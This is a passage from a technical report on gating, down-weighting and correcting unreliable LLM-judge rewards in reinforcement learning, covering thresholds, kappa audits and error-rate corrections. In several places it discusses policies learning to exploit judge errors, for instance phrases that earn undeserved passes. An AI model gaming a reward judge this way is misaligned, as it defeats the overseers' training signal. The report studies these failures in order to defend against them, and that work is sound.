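In that method, however, the rating multiplies the uplift. Because nearly every rating was 1, the judge stopped distinguishing between responses but left the uplift at full strength. The planner trained this way reached 51.54%, slightly below the 52.28% from test results alone. The uplift alone therefore did not produce the gain seen with the trained reward model.

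The value that switches a judge off depends on whether its score is added to the other reward terms or multiplied by them. An added score can be set to 0 for a whole group, which removes only the judge. Setting a multiplied score to 0 also removes the terms it multiplies, so a gate meant to remove only the judge has to set the score to 1.

A nearly constant judge can regain its influence if the training software normalizes each reward separately, as *JudgePanel* does with GDPO:

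advantage = sum over all rewards of weight × (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The table shows four responses, two of which pass a rule-based check. The judge's scores differ only by noise. The rule-based reward has a weight of 1 and the judge's reward has a weight of 0.5. The table leaves out GDPO's final normalization across the batch.

| Rule-based reward | Judge's score | Advantage when GRPO adds the rewards first | Advantage with separate normalization |
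|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.01 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.70 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| 0 | 0.68 | −1.01 | −1.71 |

When GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing, the judge's noise has little effect because the rule-based reward varies much more. Normalizing each reward separately scales the noise up to the same spread as the rule-based reward, and only the weight of 0.5 then reduces it. As a result, one of the two responses that passed is reinforced much more strongly than the other, even though they are equally good. *JudgePanel* doesn't test this with a noisy judge, so the harm in a real run is unknown.

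Separate normalization has the opposite effect when all four responses pass. GRPO would scale the judge's noise up to full size, while separate normalization would keep the weight of 0.5 and halve the noise's effect. A gate can combine the benefits by multiplying the judge's normalized advantage by g and setting g to zero when the judge's scores in a group differ by no more than its noise.

The effect can be very uneven, as with a judge that gives the top mark to 95.5% of responses. If the marks were independent, 69% of groups of eight would contain only top marks, and the judge would have no influence on them. In most of the remaining groups, only one response would get a lower mark. Normalizing the judge's marks separately would give that response a score of −2.65 before weighting, whether it had lost one point or nine.

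*JudgePanel* also changes the weights during training, but bases them on progress toward a target for each reward. A reward's weight grows while its average is below the target and shrinks once the average is above it. A minimum weight keeps every reward active. This makes sense for trustworthy rewards, because the policy learned the required format within about 50 steps and training could then focus on harder goals. But an unreliable judge could gain weight under this rule, since wrongly rejecting good responses keeps its average reward low. A judge that the policy has learned to exploit would lose weight as its scores rose, but only down to the minimum.

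### Why the gate has to keep measuring

Chen and colleagues screened judges for Thomson before training, but this measures the judges on responses that the policy may soon stop writing. Reliability can also rise and fall during a run. Before designing SCALE, Liu and colleagues examined an ordinary critic, the model that predicts future reward. Its ranking of possible actions improved overall but not steadily, and its prediction error fell and then rose.

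Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, re-examine the reward system on the policy's current responses every five training steps. The system consists of rubrics, ways of scoring them and rules for combining the scores. Each check works as follows:

1. A language model called the designer reads recent responses along with the scores that each part of the system gave them.
2. It looks for undeserved rewards, for failures that no rubric covers, and for scores that have become too similar to rank the responses.
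3. If it finds a clear problem, it proposes several changes to the system.
4. The software scores the same recent responses with the current system and with each proposed version.
5. A new version takes over only if it corrects the problem without spoiling rewards that were already sound. Otherwise the current system stays.

The designer never scores responses for training, and the reward system stays the same between checks, so it scores every response in a group by the same standard.

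Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on writing and role-play, with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. Three other models graded the results from 0 to 100.

| Reward system | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Final EvoRS system, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS, changing only the rubric criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
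| EvoRS, without the option to reject a change | 56.8 | 63.9 |
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

The third row is the best evidence against relying on one check. The reward system that EvoRS ended with did much worse on role-play when the policy trained on it from the beginning, so a system that suits the policy late in training may work poorly earlier. In writing, the differences are small, but the fixed rubric raised the share of responses with known signs of reward hacking from 7.7% in the untrained policy to 13.8%. EvoRS lowered it to 6.5%, even though the designer never saw the list of signs.

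EvoRS can change any part of the reward system, so these results don't show how much a simple on-off gate would gain from repeated checks. But its comparison on saved responses would suit such a gate. The rule-based rewards and the judge's scores are already available, so computing the advantages with and without the judge takes almost no extra computation. People or a stronger judge could then examine only the responses whose advantages change sign. The comparison can't predict what the policy will learn next, which is a reason to repeat it.

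A gate that switches a judge off also needs a way to switch it back on. SCALE can do this because it keeps training and testing its predictor even when g is zero. A judge usually stays fixed during a run, but the policy changes, and its responses may become easier to judge again. The judge must therefore keep scoring at least a sample of responses while its reward is off.

Switching the judge off doesn't undo an exploit that the policy has already learned, so the exploit may earn reward again as soon as the judge is switched back on. Before restoring the reward, the designer should check whether the judge still overrates the responses that caused the problem.

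## Choosing the threshold

The threshold is the level of doubt about a judge's score at which the gate switches off or down-weights the reward. Theory gives conditions under which a score should get no weight, but no single threshold suits every judge and task. Some designers train with several thresholds and keep the one that works best, or calibrate the threshold on responses they trust. Others use a conventional cut-off.

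### When a score should count for nothing

If a judge's errors are random, average to zero and are independent of the errors in other scores, its score is always worth something. Suppose two judges score the same response. The weighted average with the least noise uses inverse-variance weights:

weight of a judge = (1 / its noise variance) / (sum of 1 / noise variance over all judges)

In this table, the first judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.10.

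| Second judge's noise | Second judge's best weight | Noise in the weighted average | Noise in a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.089 | 0.112 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.098 | 0.255 |

As the second judge's noise grows, its weight falls quickly but never reaches zero, and adding even the noisiest judge at its proper weight is slightly better than using the first judge alone. Once the second judge's noise variance is more than three times the first's, dropping the second judge is better than taking a plain average of the two, but still worse than giving it a well-chosen weight.

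The same reasoning applies to a single judge, because the group's average also gives information about each response. If true quality has a spread of 0.05 and the judge's noise has a spread of 0.10, the best estimate of a response's quality is 20% of the way from the group average to the judge's score. If the noise has a spread of 0.20, the best estimate is 6% of the way.

Giving a score zero weight needs another justification, which shared errors can provide. If the second judge is twice as noisy as the first and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second judge's best weight is exactly zero. Hossain and colleagues measured a similar correlation, 0.56, between leading models.

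For pass/fail verdicts, the limit is a J of zero. J is positive exactly when passing responses are good more often than responses in general, even if most passing responses are bad. Gupta and Joshi note that some researchers recommend putting precision (the share of passing responses that are good) first, while others recommend maximizing J.

A systematic error can justify removing a judge because it doesn't average out. Suppose one judge is unbiased, a second overrates a certain kind of response by 0.3, and both have a noise spread of 0.10. For one response, the second judge's best weight is 0.09. For the average of 100 such responses, it is 0.001, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. The best weight gets closer to zero as training continues.

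Removing an unreliable judge reward is most justified when the policy can learn to trigger the judge's error, because overrated responses then become more common. But a gate may not have to catch every overrated response, since the policy in the arithmetic experiments stopped using an exploit that worked only half the time.

These arguments are all about a judge's errors, which disagreement between judges measures only indirectly. In the audited RaRE runs, the same judge gave the higher rating to nearly every response that the mask removed. If that judge was too lenient, these arguments support dropping its score rather than the whole response.

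### Training with several thresholds

Liu and colleagues chose the threshold for RaRE's mask by training a policy with each candidate and comparing the results. In the test shown in the table, Gemini and DeepSeek were the judges, the reward was a plain average, and the policies were scored on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The second column converts the thresholds to the ten-point rating scale that the appendix gives for this pair of judges.

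| Threshold | Smallest gap that the mask removes | Responses removed | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | – | 0% | 0.314 | 0.295 to 0.335 |
| 0.15 | 2 points | 14% | 0.251 | 0.233 to 0.271 |
| 0.25 | 3 points | 9% | 0.301 | 0.281 to 0.323 |
| 0.30 | 3 points | 5% | 0.330 | 0.312 to 0.351 |
| 0.35 | 4 points | 2% | 0.273 | 0.254 to 0.294 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a threshold of 0.15 is too aggressive, 0.35 is too permissive and 0.30 is best. The results are too noisy to support such fine distinctions. Even the intervals for no mask and the best mask overlap. Removing 2% of the responses appears to lower performance by 4.1 points, while removing 5% appears to help. It is hard to see why the mildest mask would do so much harm, so differences between training runs are a more likely explanation.

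The thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 apply the same rule, but their scores differed by 2.9 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points between runs. If so, the best of four runs with identical settings would beat an average run by about 2 points, which is more than the 1.6 points by which the best mask beat no mask.

A second test used DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini with confidence weighting, and half of the HealthBench prompts. The policy scored 0.331 with no mask, 0.235 at a threshold of 0.25, 0.365 at 0.30 and 0.337 at 0.35. The best policy scored 0.362 on the other half of the prompts, so its result did not depend on which half Liu and colleagues used to select it. But both halves tested the same trained policy, and a second training run at 0.30 might have done worse. Both tests favoured 0.30, which is mildly encouraging. The 13-point drop from 0.30 to 0.25 is less encouraging,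 because it means that either the method is very sensitive to the threshold or single runs are unreliable.

The evidence from science questions is better, because Liu and colleagues averaged five training runs for each setting and GPQA Diamond has an answer key. These are the results on the half of the questions they used to choose a threshold.

| Threshold | Score | Gain over no mask | Responses removed |
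|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.349 | – | 0% |
| 0.30 | 0.362 | 1.3 points | 29% |
| 0.40 | 0.380 | 3.1 points | 24% |
| 0.45 | 0.356 | 0.7 points | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.374 | 2.5 points | 12% |

The results support masking more than they support any particular threshold. All four masks beat no mask, and on the other half of the questions, the mask at 0.40 raised the score from 0.372 to 0.412. But the scores of the best two thresholds differ by less than one question, and the threshold between them did worse than either.

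A threshold on the gap between ratings also doesn't transfer easily. At 0.30, the mask removed 5% of responses in the first medical test and 29% in the science test, which used different judges. A designer with new judges could instead choose what share of responses to remove, then calculate the threshold from a sample of ratings.

A more reliable search would need many more runs. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 4-point gain with 80% probability takes about four runs per setting, and detecting a 1.6-point gain takes about 26. Each RaRE run took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, so repeating runs is affordable for a 4-billion-parameter policy but may not be for a large one. The search could also have selected a threshold that suits GPT-4o-mini, because GPT-4o-mini graded both medical tests and was a judge in the second.

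### Calibrating on trusted responses

Tian and colleagues describe a way to choose the cut-off without training several policies. It needs a set of clean responses, meaning ones whose training scores are known not to be inflated, and works as follows:

1. The designer splits the clean responses into two sets.
2. On the first set, the software estimates the typical gap between the training score and the anchor score, and the typical spread of that gap.
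3. For each response in the second set, it subtracts the typical gap from the response's own gap and divides by the spread.
4. It sorts these n results from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the result in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of clean responses that the designer is willing to down-weight.

Suppose the typical gap is 0.05, the spread is 0.10, and nine responses in the second set have results of −1.2, −0.8, −0.5, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.1. With α at 20%, the cut-off is the eighth-smallest result (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 1.3. A new response whose training score is 0.23 above its anchor score has a result of (0.23 − 0.05) / 0.10 = 1.8. This is 0.5 above the cut-off, so at STAR-GRPO's usual decay rate of 2, its weight is e^(−2 × 0.5), or about 0.37.

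This procedure, called conformal calibration, guarantees that the chance of down-weighting a new clean response is at most α. If the new response resembles the nine, its result is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a combined ranking. It exceeds the cut-off only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a 20% probability. With α at 5%, the formula selects the tenth of nine results, which doesn't exist, so the method sets the cut-off to infinity and never down-weights anything. A limit of 5% requires at least 19 responses in the second set.

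The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the new response among the old ones would not change any probabilities. Training undermines this assumption because it keeps changing the policy's responses. Tian and colleagues prove that the limit then rises from α to α plus the drift, where the drift is the largest change in the probability of any event involving clean responses. With an α of 5% and a drift of 0.20, the method could down-weight up to 25% of clean responses. They acknowledge that training on the policy's own responses guarantees neither exchangeability nor a small drift.

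Even without drift, the guarantee holds only on average across calibration sets. With an α of 20%, the true rate for a particular set typically differs from 20% by about 12 points if the set has nine responses, and by about 3 points if it has 199. The guarantee also averages over all kinds of response, so a 5% limit would allow the method to down-weight every clean response about a subject that makes up 5% of the data.

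The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the method catches inflated scores. That depends on how far those scores lie above the cut-off. If 90% of inflated scores exceed the cut-off by at least 1, their average weight is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−2), or about 0.22. If inflated scores look like clean ones, most of them keep their full weight.

STAR-GRPO's medical experiment did not use this calibration. It used a fixed cut-off of 1.645, which a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. With a cut-off calibrated to 5% and only clean responses, the average weight would have been at least 0.95. Instead, it stayed between about 0.70 and 0.90 for most of training, and at times the method skipped about 11% of groups. Many of the scores may have been inflated, or the fixed cut-off may have been too strict for these two judges. Failed judge calls, which also received zero weight, may explain part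 of the gap. A sample of clean responses would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Conventional cut-offs for kappa

The usual labels for kappa come from Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They described these divisions as arbitrary, and the divisions are unrelated to how much error reinforcement learning can tolerate.

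A result can easily move from one band to another. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven items on a four-point scale, and kappa was 0.74 when disagreements were weighted by the square of their size. It was 0.63 when they were weighted in proportion to their size, and 0.53, which is only moderate, when they were unweighted. If the raters had agreed on one more item, the 0.74 would have been 0.87, which counts as almost perfect.

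Whether two judges meet a fixed kappa cut-off also depends on how many responses pass. In the earlier example, kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.24 when the pass rate rose from 50% to 88%. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out and reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK always assumes 50% chance agreement for pass/fail verdicts and would give 0.68 in both cases, while AC1 would give 0.68 and 0.80. But PABAK only restates raw agreement on another scale, so two judges that pass everything would get a perfect score.

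*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticizes a published claim that a reliability below 0.7 shows that a model cannot judge, because reliability depends partly on which responses the model scored. It recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects each checklist item, measured against trusted labels.

Measuring agreement separately for each criterion can also show which part of a judge's score to distrust. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) planned to require a kappa of 0.60 between a GPT-5 judge and a human rater, but found 0.23 on 144 responses. Most of the real disagreement concerned citations and padding, where the human was more lenient. A threshold on the overall kappa would have rejected the judge's scores for correctness and completeness too.

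*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which tests whether customer-service agents lie, used fixed cut-offs to choose a judge. It compared five judges with human labels on two sets of 30 dialogues. On each set, a judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70, and people could reject at most 15% of the cases it labelled as lies. (This 15% is a share of the judge's lie labels, not the false-positive rate used to compute J.) The study used the winning judge mainly for evaluation, so the judge's success doesn't show that 0.70 is high enough for a training reward.

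| Judge | Kappa, first set | Kappa, second set | Kappa, both sets together | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.81 | No |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.77 | No |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.72 | No |

If the researchers had applied the same limits to all 60 dialogues together, all five judges would have passed. Each judge also re-graded a larger set of stored dialogues. On average, Gemini's estimates of how often agents lied differed from GPT-5.1's by 3.4 points. Claude Haiku had passed, but its estimates differed by 6.8 points. The cut-off did exclude GPT-5.4-mini, whose estimates of how often lies succeeded differed from GPT-5.1's by 19 points.

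### How accurate a judge has to be

It would be better to base a cut-off on how judges affect the policies they train. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of many judges on 2,000 answers to reasoning questions, giving the judges the correct answer each time. Half of the 2,000 answers were right, so J is twice the accuracy minus one. The researchers then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with four of these judges and a rule-based checker.

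| Source of the reward | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.22 |
| Math-Verify (rule-based) | 67.0% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 0.90 |

Gupta and Joshi report that judges at or below 81% accuracy left the policy worse than it started, while judges at or above 92% improved it. The experiment included no judge between those levels, so the dividing line could lie anywhere in that range.

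Random errors don't easily explain the harm from the weaker judges, because with every J positive they should only have slowed learning. Yan and colleagues attribute the harm to bias in the rewards. The accuracy figures may also be misleading, because they were measured on other models' answers to a mixture of questions. Math-Verify, for example, judged 85.6% of numerical answers correctly but only 55.0% of multiple-choice ones.

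Neither level would work as a general rule. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, training with a 65% accurate judge improved a policy, while training with a 77% accurate one made it worse. Accuracy also depends on what the judge can see. In *VerifyBench*, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 74.4% when it wasn't given the correct answer. Open-ended prompts often have no correct answer to give the judge.

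A judge with high overall accuracy may still be unreliable on the responses where judges disagree. Yan and colleagues built a harder test from 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two. Human reviewers found 70.9% of these answers wrong. Qwen3-4B judged 72.4% of them correctly, only 1.5 percentage points more than if it had rejected every answer.

### Small audits and separate on and off levels

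To apply any of these cut-offs, a designer has to estimate the judge's reliability from a limited number of labelled responses. The standard error of kappa is approximately:

standard error = √(raw agreement × (1 − raw agreement) / number of responses) / (1 − chance agreement)

The table shows the resulting 95% margin of error when the true kappa is 0.70.

| Responses in the audit | Half of responses pass | 88% of responses pass |
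|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±0.26 | ±0.41 |
| 100 | ±0.14 | ±0.23 |
| 400 | ±0.07 | ±0.11 |

With 30 responses, half of them passing, a measured kappa of 0.70 could reflect true agreement anywhere from moderate to almost perfect. Requiring at least 0.70 on each of two sets of 30 would reject a judge with a true kappa of 0.80 about one time in three. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), agreement on 22 of 24 items gave a kappa of 0.704, and one more disagreement would have lowered it to about 0.60 or less.

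A small audit can show that J is above zero. For the MATH-500 judge with a J of 0.50, auditing 15 right and 15 wrong answers would give a margin of about ±0.30, enough to rule out zero. But the same audit could easily miss an exploitable error. If 1% of wrong answers contain a phrase that fools the judge, there is an 86% chance that none of the 15 in the audit does.

Sampling error causes a further problem when the gate keeps measuring during a run. Suppose it checks the judge on 100 new responses at regular intervals, half of the responses pass, and the true kappa stays at 0.70. With a single cut-off at 0.70, each check is close to a coin toss, so about half of the checks would switch the judge's reward on or off even though the judge had not changed. On prompts with no other reward, training would alternate between full-sized updates and no updates.

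Using separate thresholds for switching the judge off and on reduces this flickering. If the gate switches the judge off when measured kappa falls below 0.60 and back on only when it rises above 0.80, each check has about an 8% chance of causing a switch. If the true kappa drops to 0.50, the next check still has an 88% chance of switching the judge off. Larger audits would reduce the flickering further but require more labels.

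A smooth weight also avoids sudden switches, provided that it multiplies the advantages and not the rewards, where GRPO's normalization could cancel it.

The off level should apply only to gradual changes in measured reliability. If an audit finds a phrase or format that earns undeserved passes and is becoming more common, the designer should switch the judge off immediately, even if its kappa is still above 0.80.

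## Repairing the score instead of discarding it

A designer can keep a response with a doubtful score and try to make the score more accurate, instead of masking or down-weighting it. Designers have tried scoring the response again with the same judge or a stronger one, correcting for known error rates, and smoothing the scores with a learned model.

### Asking a stronger judge

The strongest judges are often too slow to score every response. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use a cheap reward model for most comparisons and call DeepSeek-R1 only for unfamiliar ones. For each pair of responses to a prompt, the method works as follows:

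1. The reward model, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, estimates how much better one response is than the other.
2. It also computes an uncertainty, which is close to 1 for pairs that resemble its 6,766 training examples and higher for pairs that don't.
3. If the uncertainty is at or below a threshold, the estimate stands. Otherwise DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses, and its verdict counts as 2 for a win, 0 for a tie and −2 for a loss.
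4. The advantage of each response is its average difference from the other responses in the group.

The uncertainty reflects how unfamiliar a pair is, not how close the two responses are in quality. A close call between two familiar responses isn't sent to the stronger judge, which may be no better at settling a matter of taste. Disagreement between judges, the usual signal for a gate, doesn't distinguish unfamiliar pairs from close ones.

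One verdict from the judge can outweigh several of the reward model's estimates. Suppose the reward model rates response A 0.3 better than each of the other three, which gives A an advantage of 0.3. If the judge, DeepSeek-R1, takes over one comparison and decides against A, that comparison counts as −2 and the advantage becomes (−2 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3, or −0.47. The method therefore depends on the judge being right about the comparisons it receives.

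The table shows results on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons designed to detect reward models that favour style over content. The third column gives the results when the same number of calls went to randomly chosen pairs.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
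| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

Sending 44% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 brought 69% of the possible gain and took 53% of the time needed to send every pair. The saving in time was smaller than the saving in calls because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs.

The uncertainty predicts errors only loosely. Its rank correlation with accuracy on RM-Bench was −0.23, according to Xu and colleagues' conference poster. On the hardest comparisons, the reward model was right only 44.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Routing 44% of all pairs to the judge raised accuracy on these comparisons to 65.3%, well below the judge's own 78.9%. Many of the reward model's mistakes were therefore on pairs whose uncertainty was too low for them to be sent to the judge.

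Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,456 prompts with four responses each. With the reward model alone, the policy won 28.1% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to the judge raised this to 29.8%, while sending a similar number at random gave 28.5%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the gain could be chance. However, uncertainty-based routing beat random routing at all three thresholds on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, another test of open-ended answers. They didn't train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so it is unclear how much of the possible benefit routing achieved.

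Making fewer judge calls saves time during training. The judge service allowed 200 requests a minute, so judging all 1,536 pairs in a batch would have taken almost eight minutes, compared with about a minute and a half for 18% of them. A smaller judge would cost less, and Qwen3-8B reached 74.4% on the hardest comparisons. However, using a judge of the same name halved the policy's score in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*.

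Another option is to recheck only one kind of verdict. Rule-based maths checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. TinyV, a small language model that rechecks rejected answers, raised the trained policy's accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%. Rechecking only rejections works when most errors are false negatives. A judge that is too lenient would need a second check on the responses it passes.

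### Asking the same judge again

Repeated judging helps only with errors that change from call to call. If a judge is wrong about a response 10% of the time, independently on each call, the majority of five calls is wrong less than 1% of the time. At a 30% error rate, the majority is wrong 16% of the time. But if the judge is wrong about a response 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to 68%.

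Averaging five calls cuts the call-to-call variance of a graded score to a fifth. In the earlier example with a quality spread of 0.05 and a noise spread of 0.10, this would raise the correlation with true quality from 0.45 to 0.75 if all the noise varied between calls. Averaging would not remove any noise caused by the response's wording.

vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) includes a training experiment with repeated judging. The policy is an agent that operates apps on real phones, and the judge reads the goal, the agent's actions and the screenshots. At first, the judge gave each attempt one overall verdict, and meeting any one of several conditions was enough to pass. vivo AI Lab replaced this with a list of separate conditions, each tied to a particular screenshot, and required all of them to hold. It also had the judge assess each attempt five times and took the majority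 verdict. The agent's success rate rose from 72.52% to 77.42%.

vivo AI Lab made both changes together, so the experiment can't show how much the repetition contributed. The old rule probably passed some failed attempts every time, and five votes would not have corrected those. The benchmark has only 150 tasks, so the gain amounts to about seven tasks, and a single pass has a margin of error of about 7 points. The grading was careful, though. An attempt counted as a success only if several judge models agreed, and people settled the split decisions.

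With five passes, a training step with eight tasks and eight attempts per task needs 320 judgments instead of 64. The added expense may be small compared with that of running hundreds of phones, but for short written answers, judging could cost more than generating them. A designer could cut the number of calls by about half by calling the judge twice and adding three more calls only when the first two disagree. If each call independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, this takes 2.5 calls on average and leaves 1.5% of the final verdicts wrong.

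### Correcting for known error rates

If a designer knows a pass/fail judge's error rates, a formula can make its rewards right on average. The expected observed reward is the false-positive rate plus J times the true reward, as derived earlier. Solving for the true reward gives:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J

The MATH-500 judge passes 83.8% of right answers and 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.50. The correction changes the reward for a pass to 1.32 and the reward for a fail to −0.67, so the corrected reward averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

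The correction doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. Dividing by J also divides the noise, so the variance of the corrected reward is:

variance for a good response = false-negative rate × (1 − false-negative rate) / J²

variance for a bad response = false-positive rate × (1 − false-positive rate) / J²

In this table, both error rates are equal.

| Error rate | J | Corrected pass | Corrected fail | Standard deviation of the noise |
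|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.15 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 4.97 |

At a J of 0.1, the noise is about five times as large as the difference between a good and a bad response. The error rates also become harder to estimate as J shrinks. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a bound in which the number of labelled examples needed for a given relative accuracy grows as 1/J², so halving J quadruples the number needed.

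Under ordinary GRPO, the correction has no effect, because shifting and rescaling all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the observed standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors:

estimated true variance = variance of corrected rewards − [m × false-negative rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − m) × false-positive rate × (1 − false-positive rate)] / J²

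Here m is the average corrected reward in the group, and the term after the minus sign is the expected extra variance from the judge's errors. With few responses, the estimate can be badly wrong, as this table shows for groups of eight and a judge with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives.

| Responses that pass | Estimated true variance | Advantage of a pass, ordinary GRPO | Advantage of a pass, corrected |
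|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.73 | 3.08 |
| 1 | −0.09 | 2.65 | 12.5 |

A variance can't be negative, so the method replaces a negative estimate with a small positive number (assumed to be 0.01 in the last row). Dividing by the square root of that number produces a very large advantage. If all eight answers are wrong, this judge passes one or two of them 63% of the time, so the correction can reinforce false positives most strongly on the prompts the policy can't solve. Masking would be safer for groups where false positives alone could explain the number of passes.

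Dr. GRPO avoids this problem by skipping the division. But if every prompt has the same J, the correction only multiplies all the advantages by 1/J. A designer could get the same result by raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference model.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction with real reward models whose scores they converted to pass or fail. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the problems and corrupted half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs. The table gives the accuracy of the policies they trained with Dr. GRPO.

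| Task | Policy | Reward model's J | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.46 | 72.61% | 74.88% |
| Maths | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.59 | 70.90% | 73.20% |
| Maths | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.46 | 63.98% | 68.50% |
| Maths | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.59 | 52.52% | 59.21% |
| Code | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.24 | 9.01% | 10.50% |
| Code | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.24 | 8.55% | 8.68% |

The correction helped in all six cases, by up to 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in code. It also helped in all 16 Dr. GRPO comparisons with artificial random errors, though it often recovered only part of the lost accuracy. When such errors reduced J to 0.3 for Qwen3-4B on harder maths problems, accuracy fell from 52.24% to 24.87%, and the correction raised it only to 31.58%.

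The sizes of these gains are uncertain. In their GRPO experiments, El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the corrected reward without adjusting the standard deviation. By their argument, this should have no effect, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. Unless the implementation differed in some other way, this suggests that repeated runs vary by as much as many of the reported gains.

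The measured error rates may also be too low. In maths, both policies did worse with the reward model that had the higher J. That model wrongly passed only 2% of the corrupted answers, but an answer with an altered number may be easier to reject than a policy's own mistake.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) applies the same formula to agents that operate a desktop computer. A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, judges from the final screenshot whether the agent completed the task. Sumyk and Kosovan estimated the model's error rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux, using human labels on a third of their 7,560 tasks. They trained the agents with PPO, which uses a learned prediction of the reward instead of a group average.

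| Training reward | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdict, one agent for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected, one agent for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Raw verdict, one agent per system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected, one agent per system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction helped in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.1 points for the agents trained on one system and 1.6 points for the agent trained on all three. It is odd that the single-system agents gained more. Separate error rates change how much each system counts when an agent trains on all three, which could matter, but with one system the formula only shifts and rescales the reward. Much of the gain may therefore come from the scale of the reward or from variation between runs.

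A single pair of error rates can also hide large differences between prompts. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest. They also report that the share of wrong answers a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that error rates may drift during training. When J is small, they suggest limiting the corrected reward or leaving out the evaluator's low-confidence verdicts, which amounts to adding a gate.

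The correction fails when the judge's error rates vary between problems. Suppose the answer key for one problem is wrong. Of eight responses, four match the key, two are right, and two are wrong in other ways. Both right answers fail and four of the six wrong ones pass, so J for this problem is −0.67. If the designer applies an overall J of 0.25 and a false-positive rate of 25%, the reward for a pass becomes 3 and the reward for a fail becomes −1. Training then pushes the policy toward the wrong answer more strongly than it would without the correction.

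Zhu and Kang tried GRPO variants on their wrong labels, including forward correction, a related method that adjusts the update for known error rates. Even with the true rates, it didn't consistently improve on ordinary GRPO trained on the same labels. In the database task with human mistakes, policies trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected labels, and one of the five models did significantly worse than it did without forward correction. Zhu and Kang didn't test El Mansouri and colleagues' version, but it assumes the same kind of random error.

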